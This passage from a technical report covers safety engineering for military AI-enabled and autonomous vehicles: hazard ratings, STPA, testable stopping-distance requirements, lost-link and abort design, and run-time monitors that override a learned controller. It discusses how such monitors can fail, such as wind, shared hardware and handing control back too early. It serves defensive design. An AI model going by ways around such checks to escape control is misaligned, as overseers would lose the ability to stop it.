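Even so, the matrix has a cell for category 4 software and catastrophic mishaps, and its index is only 3. A program that chose that cell would not have to analyze the planner's design or code, while a cautious program that chose category 2 would have to analyze both. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its 2021 guide that a machine can influence a safety decision just by providing information, but it gave no rule for rating how much a person trusts that information.

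In the same guide, the department warns that the techniques behind the level-of-rigor tasks are likely to become insufficient as autonomous software grows. Nagy and Sivapragasam had been more definite three months earlier. They thought the full set of tasks would probably be impossible to complete for a learned function that could lead to a catastrophic mishap.

### Lowering the autonomy instead

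Nagy and Sivapragasam recommended giving learned functions less authority by aiming for category 3, which lowers the index for a catastrophic mishap from 1 to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis. Developers would have to document whether a person or conventional technology could check the learned function. If neither could, they would have to describe the function's weaknesses and the source of its training data.

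This is good advice if it leads to a real safeguard. The truck could have a simple radar circuit that applies the brakes when something is too close, whatever the neural network outputs. That circuit would be safety-critical under the standard because it exists to prevent a catastrophic mishap. Its software would need thorough analysis, but engineers could do that because the code would be short and follow explicit rules. The Military Aviation Authority similarly holds that nobody can yet prescribe how to resolve AI's verification problems without "architectural mitigation", or protection built into the structure of the system.

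The advice also creates a bad incentive. A program that can't analyze its neural network has a strong reason to find that a person could intervene, and adding a supervisor on paper is easier than adding a braking system to a truck. Category 3 doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an index of 2 still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what it means to analyze the architecture, design or code of a neural network that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

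### Proposed repairs

One proposal keeps the existing matrix and adds tasks for AI. In work funded by the Navy's weapons safety office, Nagy developed fourteen such tasks for five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding and testing. According to Green, the number of tasks a developer performs depends on the level of confidence required in the function.

The work began with a test to identify functions that need special treatment. A function qualifies if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the situations it could face. Developers must then explain why ordinary code would not be enough. They don't need machine learning if they already know every possible input and the right output for each.

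Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed that the contract require an AI development plan in which the contractor justifies the function's level of autonomy and explains why a lower level would not work. This would help against false claims about supervisors by giving reviewers a specific argument to check. But many of the plan's questions don't define a passing answer. For example, the contractor is asked whether there is enough training data, but the plan doesn't specify how much is enough.

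The researchers tried these ideas on a fictional system of two robots that walk through a town and deliver hazardous packages to one person. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. Near the end of the route, a neural network trained on artificial images takes over the steering, avoids obstacles and looks for the recipient. The exercise helped them find questions that the usual analysis leaves out, such as whether the training examples should include corrupted sensor data. It does not show that a program that answers these questions well will have fewer accidents, because no such robots were in service.

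The unfinished AI rating scale in the January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F instead uses a separate criticality matrix and index. If Nagy and Sivapragasam are right that the current ratings work for AI, a second matrix may be unnecessary, and the effort would be better spent on the tasks. A second matrix would make more sense if it measured something the first leaves out, such as how far field conditions may differ from the training data.

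The Army's Aviation and Missile Command is adapting more of the process. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the command's safety office sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a human, teamwork between human and machine, and advanced automation. The office divides the top level by whether a person can override the machine's decisions. It expects to review all of these systems for release to soldiers except those that no one can override. This boundary is useful, but it raises the same question as category 2, because an override doesn't help if it comes too late.

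The office also uses system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might give them. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the supply truck's brakes can illustrate:

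- The software doesn't brake for a person in the road.
- It brakes for a shadow while another truck is following closely.
- It brakes for a real obstacle, but too late.
- It releases the brakes before the truck has stopped.

Analysts can do this without understanding the network's weights, and the second case may involve no broken part. They can use the results to set limits on the braking function and to design tests that check those limits. But STPA does not show how often the network will misclassify a shadow as a person.

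The Army office has tried STPA on a planned family of aircraft and the systems around them. Mutuel reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that drew on several disciplines. This is some evidence that the method finds problems early, though Mutuel does not say how many it found or compare it with the usual analysis. Mutuel considers such methods a way forward but "not a complete solution".

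The new rating rules are at an earlier stage. The office has started to update AMCOM Regulation 385-17, its software safety policy, to cover applications with AI. The update is meant to address the criteria for severity and control authority, the level of rigor, and how software problems count toward the whole system's risk. Mutuel does not give the new criteria, so it is unclear how the supply truck would be rated under them.

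A regulation from a single command can't give all the services a common method. The 2018 joint implementation guide predates these proposals, and the February 2025 guidebook is about testing. Mutuel's chart of planned revisions places AI and machine learning in MIL-STD-882F, the possible next edition of the standard.

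## Turning a concern into a requirement that can be tested

A program doesn't have to wait for new rating rules to write better requirements. Engineers can turn a general worry into something testers can check in five steps:

1. State the concern as a condition that could lead to harm.
2. Find the actions, or failures to act, that could bring about this condition.
3. Set the conditions in which people may use the function.
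4. Write what the system must do and what it must never do.
5. Give each requirement a number, a test and an owner.

A small unarmed supply vehicle can illustrate all five. It drives itself along a marked track to soldiers at a forward position, at 5 meters per second. An operator watches over a radio link and can stop it. The vehicle can't recognize people, so the soldiers stay at least 15 meters away while it is moving. (All figures for this vehicle are illustrative.)

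### Stating the concern

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide lists 13 safety concerns and four performance concerns as a starting point for analysts. Some entries are harms, such as injury to friendly troops, while others are only possible causes of harm, such as loss of communications. The entry "Unsafe UxS returns to base" doesn't specify what makes the system unsafe.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the Army's aviation safety office has tried, has stricter rules for this step. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) separates losses from hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Designers should be able to control the hazard, and its description should not include words such as "unsafe", "unintended"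 or "accidental", which don't specify what they have to prevent.

By these rules, a hazard would be the supply vehicle traveling more than 15 meters while nobody can stop it, which could kill or injure a soldier. A lost radio link is not a hazard, because the vehicle could lose its link while parked without putting anyone at risk. Reversing the hazard gives a first, general constraint that the vehicle must not travel more than 15 meters while nobody can stop it.

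### Finding the unsafe actions

STPA treats accidents as a problem of control rather than of failure (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In the supply vehicle's control diagram, the operator sends commands to the vehicle's computer, which controls the motor and brakes. The computer receives the wheel speed, and the operator receives the vehicle's position. Drawing the diagram alone can expose a gap. If the operator's screen shows the last known position but not how old it is, the operator can't tell a stopped vehicle from one that has lost its link and is still moving.

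Analysts then check each command for the same four kinds of problem as with the supply truck's brakes. They write down the circumstances that make the command dangerous, then reverse that statement to get a requirement.

| Problem | Unsafe action | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The computer doesn't brake when the link drops and the vehicle is moving | The computer must brake whenever the link drops and the vehicle is moving |
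| Present | The computer starts the motor when the link returns, without a new order | The computer must not start the motor after a lost link without a new order |
| Badly timed | The computer brakes too late to stop within 15 meters | The computer must brake early enough to stop within 15 meters |
| Too short | The computer releases the brakes on a slope before the operator is back in control | The computer must hold the brakes until the operator releases them |

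Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but analysts can still overlook cases within a category because they have to think of the circumstances themselves.

The badly timed case can happen even when every part works as designed. The computer declares the link lost after 2 seconds without a valid message and takes another 0.5 seconds to start braking. At 5 meters per second, the vehicle covers 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 meters in that time. The brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs another 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 meters to stop. The total is 18.75 meters, which is 3.75 meters too far.

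The last step is to look for causes, including reasons why a correct command might have too little effect. Here are four for the supply vehicle:

- The radio receiver keeps passing on the last message it stored, so the computer never registers a gap.
- The control station sends automatic "still connected" messages after its screen has frozen.
- The link lets through one message every 1.9 seconds. The 2-second timer never runs out, but most of the operator's stop commands don't arrive.
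- The computer commands the brakes correctly, but they are wet.

The first cause leads to a requirement that each message carry a number so the computer can reject repeats. The second shows that the link can work while no one is in control.

Leveson and Thomas describe a military accident in which nothing broke, but they give no date or source. As a planned test required, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. Apparently nobody knew that the software could make this substitution.

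### Comparison with failure-based methods

Two older methods start from failures. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, begins with a harmful event and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with each part and identifies how it could fail and what effects each failure would have.

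A fault tree can estimate how often a known combination of failures will occur. If the supply vehicle's link drops once every 10 hours and its brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, the two will coincide about once in 100,000 hours. But the link will drop 10,000 times in those 100,000 hours, and each time it drops while the vehicle is at full speed, the vehicle will overrun its limit even if the brakes work. The fault tree would include this kind of overrun only if the analyst already suspected the timer setting.

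A careful team might still find the late braking without STPA, because the functional hazard analysis in MIL-STD-882E also covers functions that operate at the wrong time.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They have an interest in the result, since Leveson created the method. In an independent check, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied the three methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, which supports the claim about coverage. It also took longer, which counts against the claim about cost, at least for novices. The experiment was small, however, and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily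 prevent more accidents.

Researchers have applied STPA to several kinds of unmanned system. *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021) applies it to a model in which one operator supervises several aircraft, because traditional methods could not handle the complexity or guide the early design. *Systems theoretic process analysis applied to Air Force acquisition technical requirements development* (Summers, 2018) analyzes an unmanned aircraft converted from a general aviation type and finds the method compatible with the military airworthiness handbook. *STPA Guide* (Berger) uses an autonomous work machine, the closest civilian parallel to the supply vehicle, as its running example.

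This research rarely leads to tests. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 studies of cars, ships, drones and other machines that use machine learning. All the studies produced requirements, but only four produced test cases, and only two examined how the developers had built the system as well as how it operated. Leaving out development is a serious omission for learned functions. If a person detector misses soldiers in winter camouflage because its training images showed none, a diagram of the vehicle in operation won't reveal why. Qi and colleagues therefore extend the diagram to data collection and training, which gives analysts more places to look but doesn't yet show that they will find the faults that matter.

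The output of STPA can also be hard to manage. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle at the car parts maker Continental. The handbook published a year later recommends no more than about ten hazards.

A program can't fix 129 things at once, and STPA gives it little help in deciding which are most likely. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) lists this as a limitation of the method. It matters for American programs because the military risk matrix requires a probability for each mishap. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) proposes a matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards. Engineers then don't have to invent a failure rate for software, but the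 matrix could give the same rating to a daily problem and a very rare one.

The methods work best together. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the driverless car company uses fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and suggests that STPA may be better at spotting dangerous interactions. For the supply vehicle, engineers could use STPA to find the late braking, and then use a fault tree to estimate how often the brakes will fail.

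### Setting the conditions of use

A rule that is sensible in one setting can cause trouble in another. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. On a Washington State ferry, the ship's movement set off the devices, and the cars had to be towed ashore. The designers presumably assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen.

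Writing down the conditions of use makes such assumptions explicit. For example, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), from the Air Force Research Laboratory, applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test before anyone had built the system. A neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with a crewed one, while separate software prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside the test area. Flights would be limited to daylight and good visibility, between a minimum and a maximum altitude, with no other traffic nearby except a plane taking photographs.

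Each of these conditions removes some hazards. For example, the minimum altitude prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. If another aircraft came too close, a safety pilot aboard would take control.

The supply vehicle has no safety pilot, so the program has to decide who or what will notice when a condition no longer holds.

| Condition | Who or what checks it | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
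| Track slopes by 5% or less | Engineers survey the route | They choose another route |
| Cargo weighs 500 kg or less | Soldiers weigh it before loading | They remove some of it |
| Track is dry | Operator watches the video | Operator stops the vehicle |
| Soldiers are at least 15 meters away | A soldier at the destination | The soldier radios the operator, who stops the vehicle |

The last two checks in the table depend on the operator being able to stop the vehicle, which the operator cannot do if the link is lost. If it starts to rain just before the link drops, the vehicle may need more than 15 meters to stop. The program could tell the operator not to start a trip when rain is likely, or set the speed low enough for a wet track.

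### What the system must never do

Most requirements describe what a system must do and how well, while a negative requirement states what it must never do. STPA already produces many negative requirements, but military programs often leave such limits implicit.

*Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, June 2026), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that programs should give negative requirements, which state what a system must not do, the same standing as other requirements. Engineers can't list in advance everything that learned software might do, so a description of the desired behavior doesn't rule out enough. The problem is worse for undersea vehicles, the study's main focus, because satellite links don't work at depth and acoustic links are slow and unreliable. An operator often can't step in, so the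 limits have to be built into the vehicle.

The study's examples include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on what the vehicle may do near sensitive infrastructure, and a rule to abort the mission when sensors degrade. Each ban should trace back to a specific hazard or to a legal or ethical limit. The study mostly leaves finding the hazards to the reader, but STPA can provide a procedure for it.

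The most useful part of the proposal is its rule for updates. Developers may retrain the mission software, but the list of forbidden behaviors stays the same, and the program tests for those behaviors again after every change. This would at least set a minimum standard for retrained networks, which MIL-STD-882E doesn't do.

Fasano and Silva would also put the limits in separate software. They divide the vehicle's software into containers, which are packages that run apart from one another. One container plans and carries out the mission. Another, called the sidecar, checks the first one's decisions against the negative requirements and blocks any that break them. Ideally a different contractor would write the sidecar, or an independent authority would certify it, so that a team rewarded for mission performance couldn't loosen the limits. The sidecar is one type of run-time monitor.

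The separation is weaker than it sounds because the study doesn't require a separate physical system. If both containers run on one computer, a crash or a power failure could stop both. Running stability checks on a different processor, as in the Department of Defense's 2021 example, would avoid some of these shared failures. The sidecar also needs its own information. If it relies on the mission software to identify a nearby ship as civilian, it will repeat any mistake the software makes.

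A sidecar that can only block commands is not always enough. If the supply vehicle loses its link and the computer does nothing, there is no command to block, and the vehicle keeps moving. The sidecar would need to be able to apply the brakes itself.

Some of the proposed rules would also be much easier to write as software than others. A boundary on a map is a set of coordinates, but Fasano and Silva want the sidecar to enforce ethical boundaries and rules of engagement as well, which often depend on judgments that no sensor can supply.

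The study is qualitative, draws only on unclassified sources, and applies the framework on paper to an imaginary undersea surveillance vehicle. Fasano and Silva acknowledge that they haven't validated the framework on a real program and that their conclusions about reducing risk are inferences. They make a good case that the arrangement could fit into existing procurement, but nobody yet knows whether a sidecar would stop a real vehicle from doing something dangerous, or how often it would interrupt a mission unnecessarily.

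### Adding a number, a test and an owner

STPA can show which number a requirement needs, but not its value. In the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system, several limits are still "TBD" (to be determined). For the supply vehicle, the limit is the 15 meters that the soldiers keep clear, which the design doesn't currently meet.

Stronger brakes are not a practical answer. The vehicle travels 12.5 meters before it starts to brake, which leaves 2.5 meters for stopping. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, two and a half times what the current brakes can achieve, and the cargo might fall off.

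The program could instead shorten the time-out, which is how long the computer waits before declaring the link lost. With a time-out of 1.25 seconds, the vehicle travels 5 × 1.75 = 8.75 meters before braking and 6.25 meters while braking, for a total of exactly 15 meters.

The shorter time-out causes more unnecessary stops, each of which leaves the cargo stranded, perhaps within range of the enemy. If the control station sends four messages a second, the original time-out stops the vehicle at the eighth missing message in a row, and the shorter one at the fifth. If one message in ten goes missing at random, the vehicle would stop unnecessarily about once every eight hours of driving with the shorter time-out, compared with once every 8,000 hours with the original. Real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when the vehicle is behind a hill, so the program should measure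 the losses on the actual track.

The other repair is to keep the 2-second time-out and drive more slowly. The highest speed v that meets the limit is the solution of 2.5v + v²/4 = 15, about 4.2 meters per second. A 5-kilometer trip would then take almost 20 minutes, about three minutes longer than before.

Both repairs work only on level ground. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking from 2 to about 1.5 meters per second squared. The vehicle then needs about 17 meters to stop with the shorter time-out and more than 16 meters at the lower speed. Combining a time-out of 1.25 seconds with a speed of 4.5 meters per second reduces the distance to about 14.6 meters. This combination causes the unnecessary stops and also adds about two minutes to a 5-kilometer trip.

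The program can now write the requirement:

> At any speed up to 4.5 m/s, with up to 500 kg of cargo, on a dry track that slopes by no more than 5%, the vehicle shall stop within 15 m of where it received the last valid message. It shall not move again until the link is working and the operator sends a new drive command.

The first sentence sets a distance and leaves the time-out to the designers, so they could later choose better brakes and a longer time-out without rewriting the requirement. The distance is measured from the last valid message because testers can find that moment in the vehicle's records. The second sentence is a negative requirement with a clear end point.

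To test the stopping distance, testers load the vehicle with 500 kilograms, drive it down a 5% slope at 4.5 meters per second and cut the link at different moments between messages. Any stop longer than 15 meters is a failure. The expected margin is only 0.4 meters, so they need to measure the distance to within a few centimeters. They should repeat the test with a receiver that keeps passing on old messages. To test the second sentence, they restore the link without sending a drive command and check that the vehicle does not move. The number of repetitions depends on how much confidence the program needs.

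It's important to test the whole vehicle. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2015) argues that the usual practice of evaluating components in isolation is ineffective at finding safety deficiencies in complex systems. In the original supply vehicle, for example, the timer would pass a bench test by running out after exactly 2 seconds, and the brakes would pass a track test by delivering the specified deceleration. Only testing the two together would reveal the extra 3.75 meters.

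The requirement also needs an owner, because later changes can undo it without anyone noticing. A radio engineer who receives complaints about needless stops might set the time-out back to 2 seconds without knowing why someone had shortened it. The program could make its lead safety engineer the owner, with the right to block any change to the radio, timer, brakes or top speed until testers have measured the stopping distance again. Fasano and Silva similarly argue that when nobody formally writes down negative requirements, no single authority is clearly responsible for maintaining the limits as the system changes.

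### Common faults in written requirements

Some requirements look firm but give a tester little or nothing to check. Here are four that a program might write for the supply vehicle, with possible corrections.

| Draft | Correction |
|---|---|
| The vehicle shall operate safely near troops. | Inside the marked unloading area, the vehicle shall not exceed 1 m/s. |
| The vehicle shall stop when it detects a lost link. | The vehicle shall stop within 15 m of its position when it received the last valid message. |
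| The vehicle shall never leave the track. | While the estimated position error is below 2 m, the computer shall not choose a path more than 3 m from the center of the track. If the error reaches 2 m, it shall start braking within 0.5 s. |
| The vehicle shall stop for any person in its path. | In tall grass marked on the route map, the vehicle shall not exceed 3 m/s and shall stop before it reaches an adult-sized dummy lying in its path. |

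Two honest testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the vehicle operated "safely," but they would soon agree on whether it exceeded 1 meter per second. At that speed and with the shorter time-out, it would travel about 2 meters on level ground after the last valid message before stopping. One speed limit doesn't cover everything "safely" was meant to cover, so the program will need several requirements to replace that word.

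The words "when it detects" make the requirement apply only after detection, so a vehicle that took a full minute to detect the lost link could still pass. Leveson and Thomas warn against a similar mistake in describing unsafe actions, where the analyst writes down what the controller believes instead of the actual condition.

No designer can promise that the vehicle will **never** leave the track, since the edge could collapse or another truck could push it off. Fasano and Silva's ban on entering restricted areas has the same problem, because an undersea vehicle with a dead battery can drift across a boundary. They define negative requirements as applying "under any conditions", but their test plan covers only defined conditions. The corrected requirement limits what the computer may choose and specifies what it must do when it no longer has an accurate position estimate. With an error of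 up to 2 meters, the vehicle could still be 5 meters from the center, so engineers need to clear that much ground on each side. The correction doesn't rule out collapsing edges or collisions, so the program should record them as separate hazards and let an official decide whether to accept them.

Suppose the program adds a sensor that detects a standing adult at 40 meters but a person lying in tall grass only at 6 meters. At 4.5 meters per second, the vehicle needs about 7.3 meters to react and stop on level ground, so it would hit the person in the grass even if the sensor and brakes worked perfectly. At 3 meters per second it needs 3.75 meters, so it could stop in time. The slower speed helps only if the sensor detects the person at all, so the program also needs a limit on how often the sensor may miss someone.

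## Designing limits, safe states and human control

The supply vehicle can safely brake when it loses its link because it drives on a marked track and soldiers keep their distance. A truck that braked on a railway crossing would be in more danger than before, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. Designers therefore have to choose a safe response for each kind of vehicle and situation. They also have to give people a way to intervene, and build in limits that work even if no one does.

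### Choosing a safe state

The Department of Defense distinguishes a system's mode, which is what people are using it for, from its state, which is the condition its parts are in. A state can be safe in one mode and dangerous in another. A spinning propeller is normal in flight but dangerous during maintenance, when a mechanic may be standing next to it. The safety of the usual responses to a failure also depends on the circumstances.

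| Response | Where it works | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ground vehicle on an empty track | Blocks the vehicles behind it, perhaps under fire |
| Return to base | Drone with enough fuel and a clear route | Brings an armed weapon back to its crew |
| Circle and wait | Drone in empty airspace | Uses the fuel needed to get home |
| Shut down | Vehicle parked on level ground | Lets a truck roll downhill, or a drone fall |
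| Carry on | Submarine that is meant to be out of contact | Continues a mission the operator would have canceled |

The safe response to a lost link can change several times in one trip. If a fixed-wing drone on a coastal patrol mission loses its link on the runway, it should brake and cut its engine. Just after takeoff, it should keep climbing, because a sharp turn at low speed could make it stall. Over open water, it can circle while it tries to reconnect. If it no longer has the fuel to get home, the safest choice may be to ditch in an empty stretch of sea. The department lists crashing in a safe zone as a possible response, and it advises programs to protect people before machines.

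Designers could store these choices aboard the drone as a table. With six phases of flight and five kinds of failure, the table has 30 entries, and the drone has to determine which one applies. If its altimeter is wrong just after takeoff, it may pick the entry for cruising.

A response to a failure won't work if it depends on the part that failed. The unmanned boat that spun in circles after its steering cable snapped couldn't have returned to port, because that also takes steering, but shutting off the engine would have worked. Some failures are also hard to detect, especially in crewed vehicles converted to unmanned use with an add-on kit. The kit may send a correct brake command but receive no sign that the truck's old brake line is leaking.

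The department recommends that a system power up with its propulsion off and its weapons disabled. That makes sense in a hangar, but it would cut the engine of a drone whose computer restarts in flight. To avoid this, the drone needs a stored record of its last state and some independent sign that it is airborne, such as airspeed.

### Losing the link

Most interruptions are short, so a lost-link response usually needs several stages. The drone might fly on for a few seconds, climb to improve reception, circle for a while, and finally head home. Fuel limits how long it can circle. Suppose it cruises at 30 meters per second and is 27 kilometers from base, which is 15 minutes away in still air. To keep a ten-minute reserve, it has to leave when it has 25 minutes of fuel left. Against a headwind of 10 meters per second, however, the trip takes 22.5 minutes, and the drone would arrive with only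 two and a half minutes of fuel. The time to leave should therefore depend on the measured wind. (All figures for this drone are illustrative.)

The drone also needs a place to go when it loses its link. The department warns that a drone with no return point in its navigation software would keep flying out of range. Some missions go too far for the drone to return, so the department recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before and during the mission. These points can go out of date while the link is down, because troops may move into a field that was empty at takeoff or a ship may change position.

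Reconnecting has its own hazards. In one of the department's examples, a drone loses its link just after it receives an order to fire. If the link returns, the drone and its weapons should "default to the planned or expected state," which could mean canceling the order or carrying it out.

A time limit on the order would solve this. The department suggests a time of validity for safety-significant commands, and a limit on how long the communication system treats undelivered messages as valid. An order to fire would then lapse during the outage, and the operator would have to look at the target again and send a new order. But expiry times only work if the clocks agree. If orders expire after two seconds and the drone's clock is three seconds ahead of the control station's, the drone will reject every order. Designers might reasonably exempt the abort command from expiring.

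A predictable response also helps an enemy. Someone who knows that the drone flies home when it loses its link can end the mission with a jammer, or follow the drone back to its crew.

### Aborting a mission

An abort function lets a person stop what the machine is doing and put it into a safe state. The department recommends keeping this function separate from both ordinary manual control and the AI software, so that a fault in either can't block it. It may also need its own command path. A second radio on a different frequency would protect against a broken transmitter, but not against a power failure aboard the vehicle.

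Designers have to decide which functions an abort command stops. An operator who wants to stop a drone from firing doesn't want to stop its engine. The department advises programs to identify which functions people can abort and to name the function in the command. But an operator in a hurry has no time to read a long menu, so two buttons, one for "hold fire" and one for "end the mission", may work better than ten.

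Accidental aborts are a hazard too. The department describes a switch that requires two independent actions in a fixed order, but it also wants the abort to take effect in time. These aims conflict because, if the extra action takes one second, a ground vehicle moving at 10 meters per second travels another 10 meters. A sensible compromise is to require two actions for anything irreversible, such as self-destruction, and one for anything a person can easily undo, such as holding fire. The department suggests that several people be able to order a ceasefire at test ranges. This makes false alarms more likely, but there they usually only delay the test.

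Every abort also has a latest moment at which it can work. For example, no command can keep a missile on its rail once its motor has lit. A requirement should state that moment so that operators don't rely on an abort that can no longer work. Operators should also get an acknowledgment that the abort worked. If none arrives, they can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost, so they will send the command again. Repeating the command must therefore do no harm, as it could if a second press of the abort button resumed the operation.

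### Handing over control

Operators transfer control of a vehicle when it moves out of radio range, when one of them has too much to do, or when a control station is under threat. Under the department's procedure, the first operator keeps control until the second station confirms that it has all the data it needs, then sends a message telling the second operator to take over.

Any of these messages can get lost. If the last one does, the first operator believes that the second is in control while the second is still waiting, so nobody is flying the drone. Another confirmation doesn't solve the problem, because it can also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can fully solve it.

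The practical remedy is to have the vehicle keep track of which station controls it. It accepts commands from one station at a time and switches only after receiving both a release from the old station and an acceptance from the new one. If either message is missing, the old station stays in control. The vehicle also reports its current controller in every status message. An operator may still be mistaken for a few seconds about who has control, but two people can't steer at once. This fits the department's advice that a vehicle should accept commands from a single authorized source at a time.

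Before the new station can accept control, its settings should match the vehicle's current ones. If the throttle is at 60% on the old console and at idle on the new one, the engine will slow down the moment control passes. The new station also needs the latest recovery point, fuel state and weapon status, because the new operator hasn't seen how the mission developed.

In an emergency there may be no time for this. The department acknowledges that a control station with technical problems may be unable to transfer control, and that another operator may have to take it. But a rule that lets one station take over without the other's release could help an intruder do the same. A program could allow such a takeover only after the old station has been silent for a set time and the commander has given a separate authorization.

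### Giving the supervisor information and time

The department wants the display to show a vehicle's real-time status alongside its commanded status. A mismatch warns the supervisor of a problem, such as a boat's engine running when it is supposed to be in neutral. The department also suggests time stamps on sensor data, so that the supervisor can tell if a picture is 40 seconds old. If one person supervises five drones, all five must stay on the display until the mission ends, because a drone that drops off the screen is often the one with a problem.

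People fail too, and the department recommends that the system detect when whoever is in control is performing poorly and notify the operator or commander. The system could measure how long a human operator takes to answer routine prompts, but slow answers might also mean the operator is dealing with something more important.

Giving the operator enough time to act is harder. The department gives the example of an operator who must regain control after civilians enter the path of a robotic convoy, but it doesn't say how much time is enough. Designers can create more time by lowering the convoy's speed, raising the alarm earlier, or choosing what happens if the operator does nothing.

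What the system does when its supervisor doesn't respond matters a great deal. Suppose the convoy's software detects something unclear on the road. It can continue unless the supervisor objects, or it can slow down and stop unless the supervisor approves continuing. If the supervisor is distracted, the first design could kill someone, while the second would only delay the convoy. A weapon system clearly shouldn't fire if the supervisor doesn't answer.

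Requests for approval lose their value if there are too many. If six vehicles each ask once every five minutes, the supervisor gets 72 requests an hour. If only one in 100 involves a real danger, the supervisor will probably start approving them without checking. Designers therefore need to set limits on false alarms as well as on missed dangers.

### How a run-time monitor works

When no person can react in time, simple software can watch the complex software and take over at a set limit. The arrangement has four parts:

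1. **A complex controller** steers the vehicle. It may be a neural network that engineers can't fully analyze.
2. **A monitor** checks a few measurable things, such as position, speed and height. It is short enough for engineers to verify.
3. **A switching rule** sets the moment when the monitor takes control away.
4. **A recovery action** brings the vehicle back to safety. It is a simple maneuver that engineers have tested thoroughly.

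Suppose the patrol drone must not cross a boundary, and the recovery action is a level turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The turn radius is v²/(g × tan 30°), where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 meters per second, it is about 159 meters. The drone travels another 15 meters if the switch takes half a second, and its position may be off by 10 meters. The monitor must therefore take over at least 184 meters from the boundary.

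This figure is correct only in still air. A wind of 10 meters per second blowing toward the boundary carries the drone along throughout the turn and raises the distance to about 281 meters. In that wind, a monitor using the still-air rule would work as specified and still let the drone cross the boundary by almost 100 meters.

The designers also need a rule for when the monitor returns control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the drone is heading away from the boundary, the complex controller may turn the drone straight back. This could repeat until the drone runs out of fuel. The monitor could instead wait until the drone is 500 meters inside the boundary, or hand control to an operator the third time this happens.

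The department's 2021 guide calls such a safeguard a "deterministic checkpoint", a point where a person or software reviews what the autonomous function plans to do and can block it. As an example of a software checkpoint, the guide cites the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The standard describes how a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions, all carefully built and checked, limit a complex function that has not been built and checked with the same care.

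The term also covers approval by a human, and people are not deterministic. The same operator may approve a plan in the morning and reject it at night. The department's argument that engineers can verify a checkpoint therefore applies only to software checkpoints.

A program with a hard boundary should both check the planned route and monitor the drone's position in flight. Wind may push the drone across the boundary even if the planned route stays well inside it. A monitor that tracks position would detect this, but it might detect a bad plan only when the drone is near the boundary, whereas a route check would catch it before takeoff.

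### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from a crewed fighter, the F-16. The pilot is the complex controller, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the software predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with an onboard terrain map. If the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear, according to a description quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website.

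According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, the designers ranked the system's aims in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. This ranking favors intervening only at the last moment, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

In testing that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes the latest total, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. The Air Force had expected the system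 to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining years of service.

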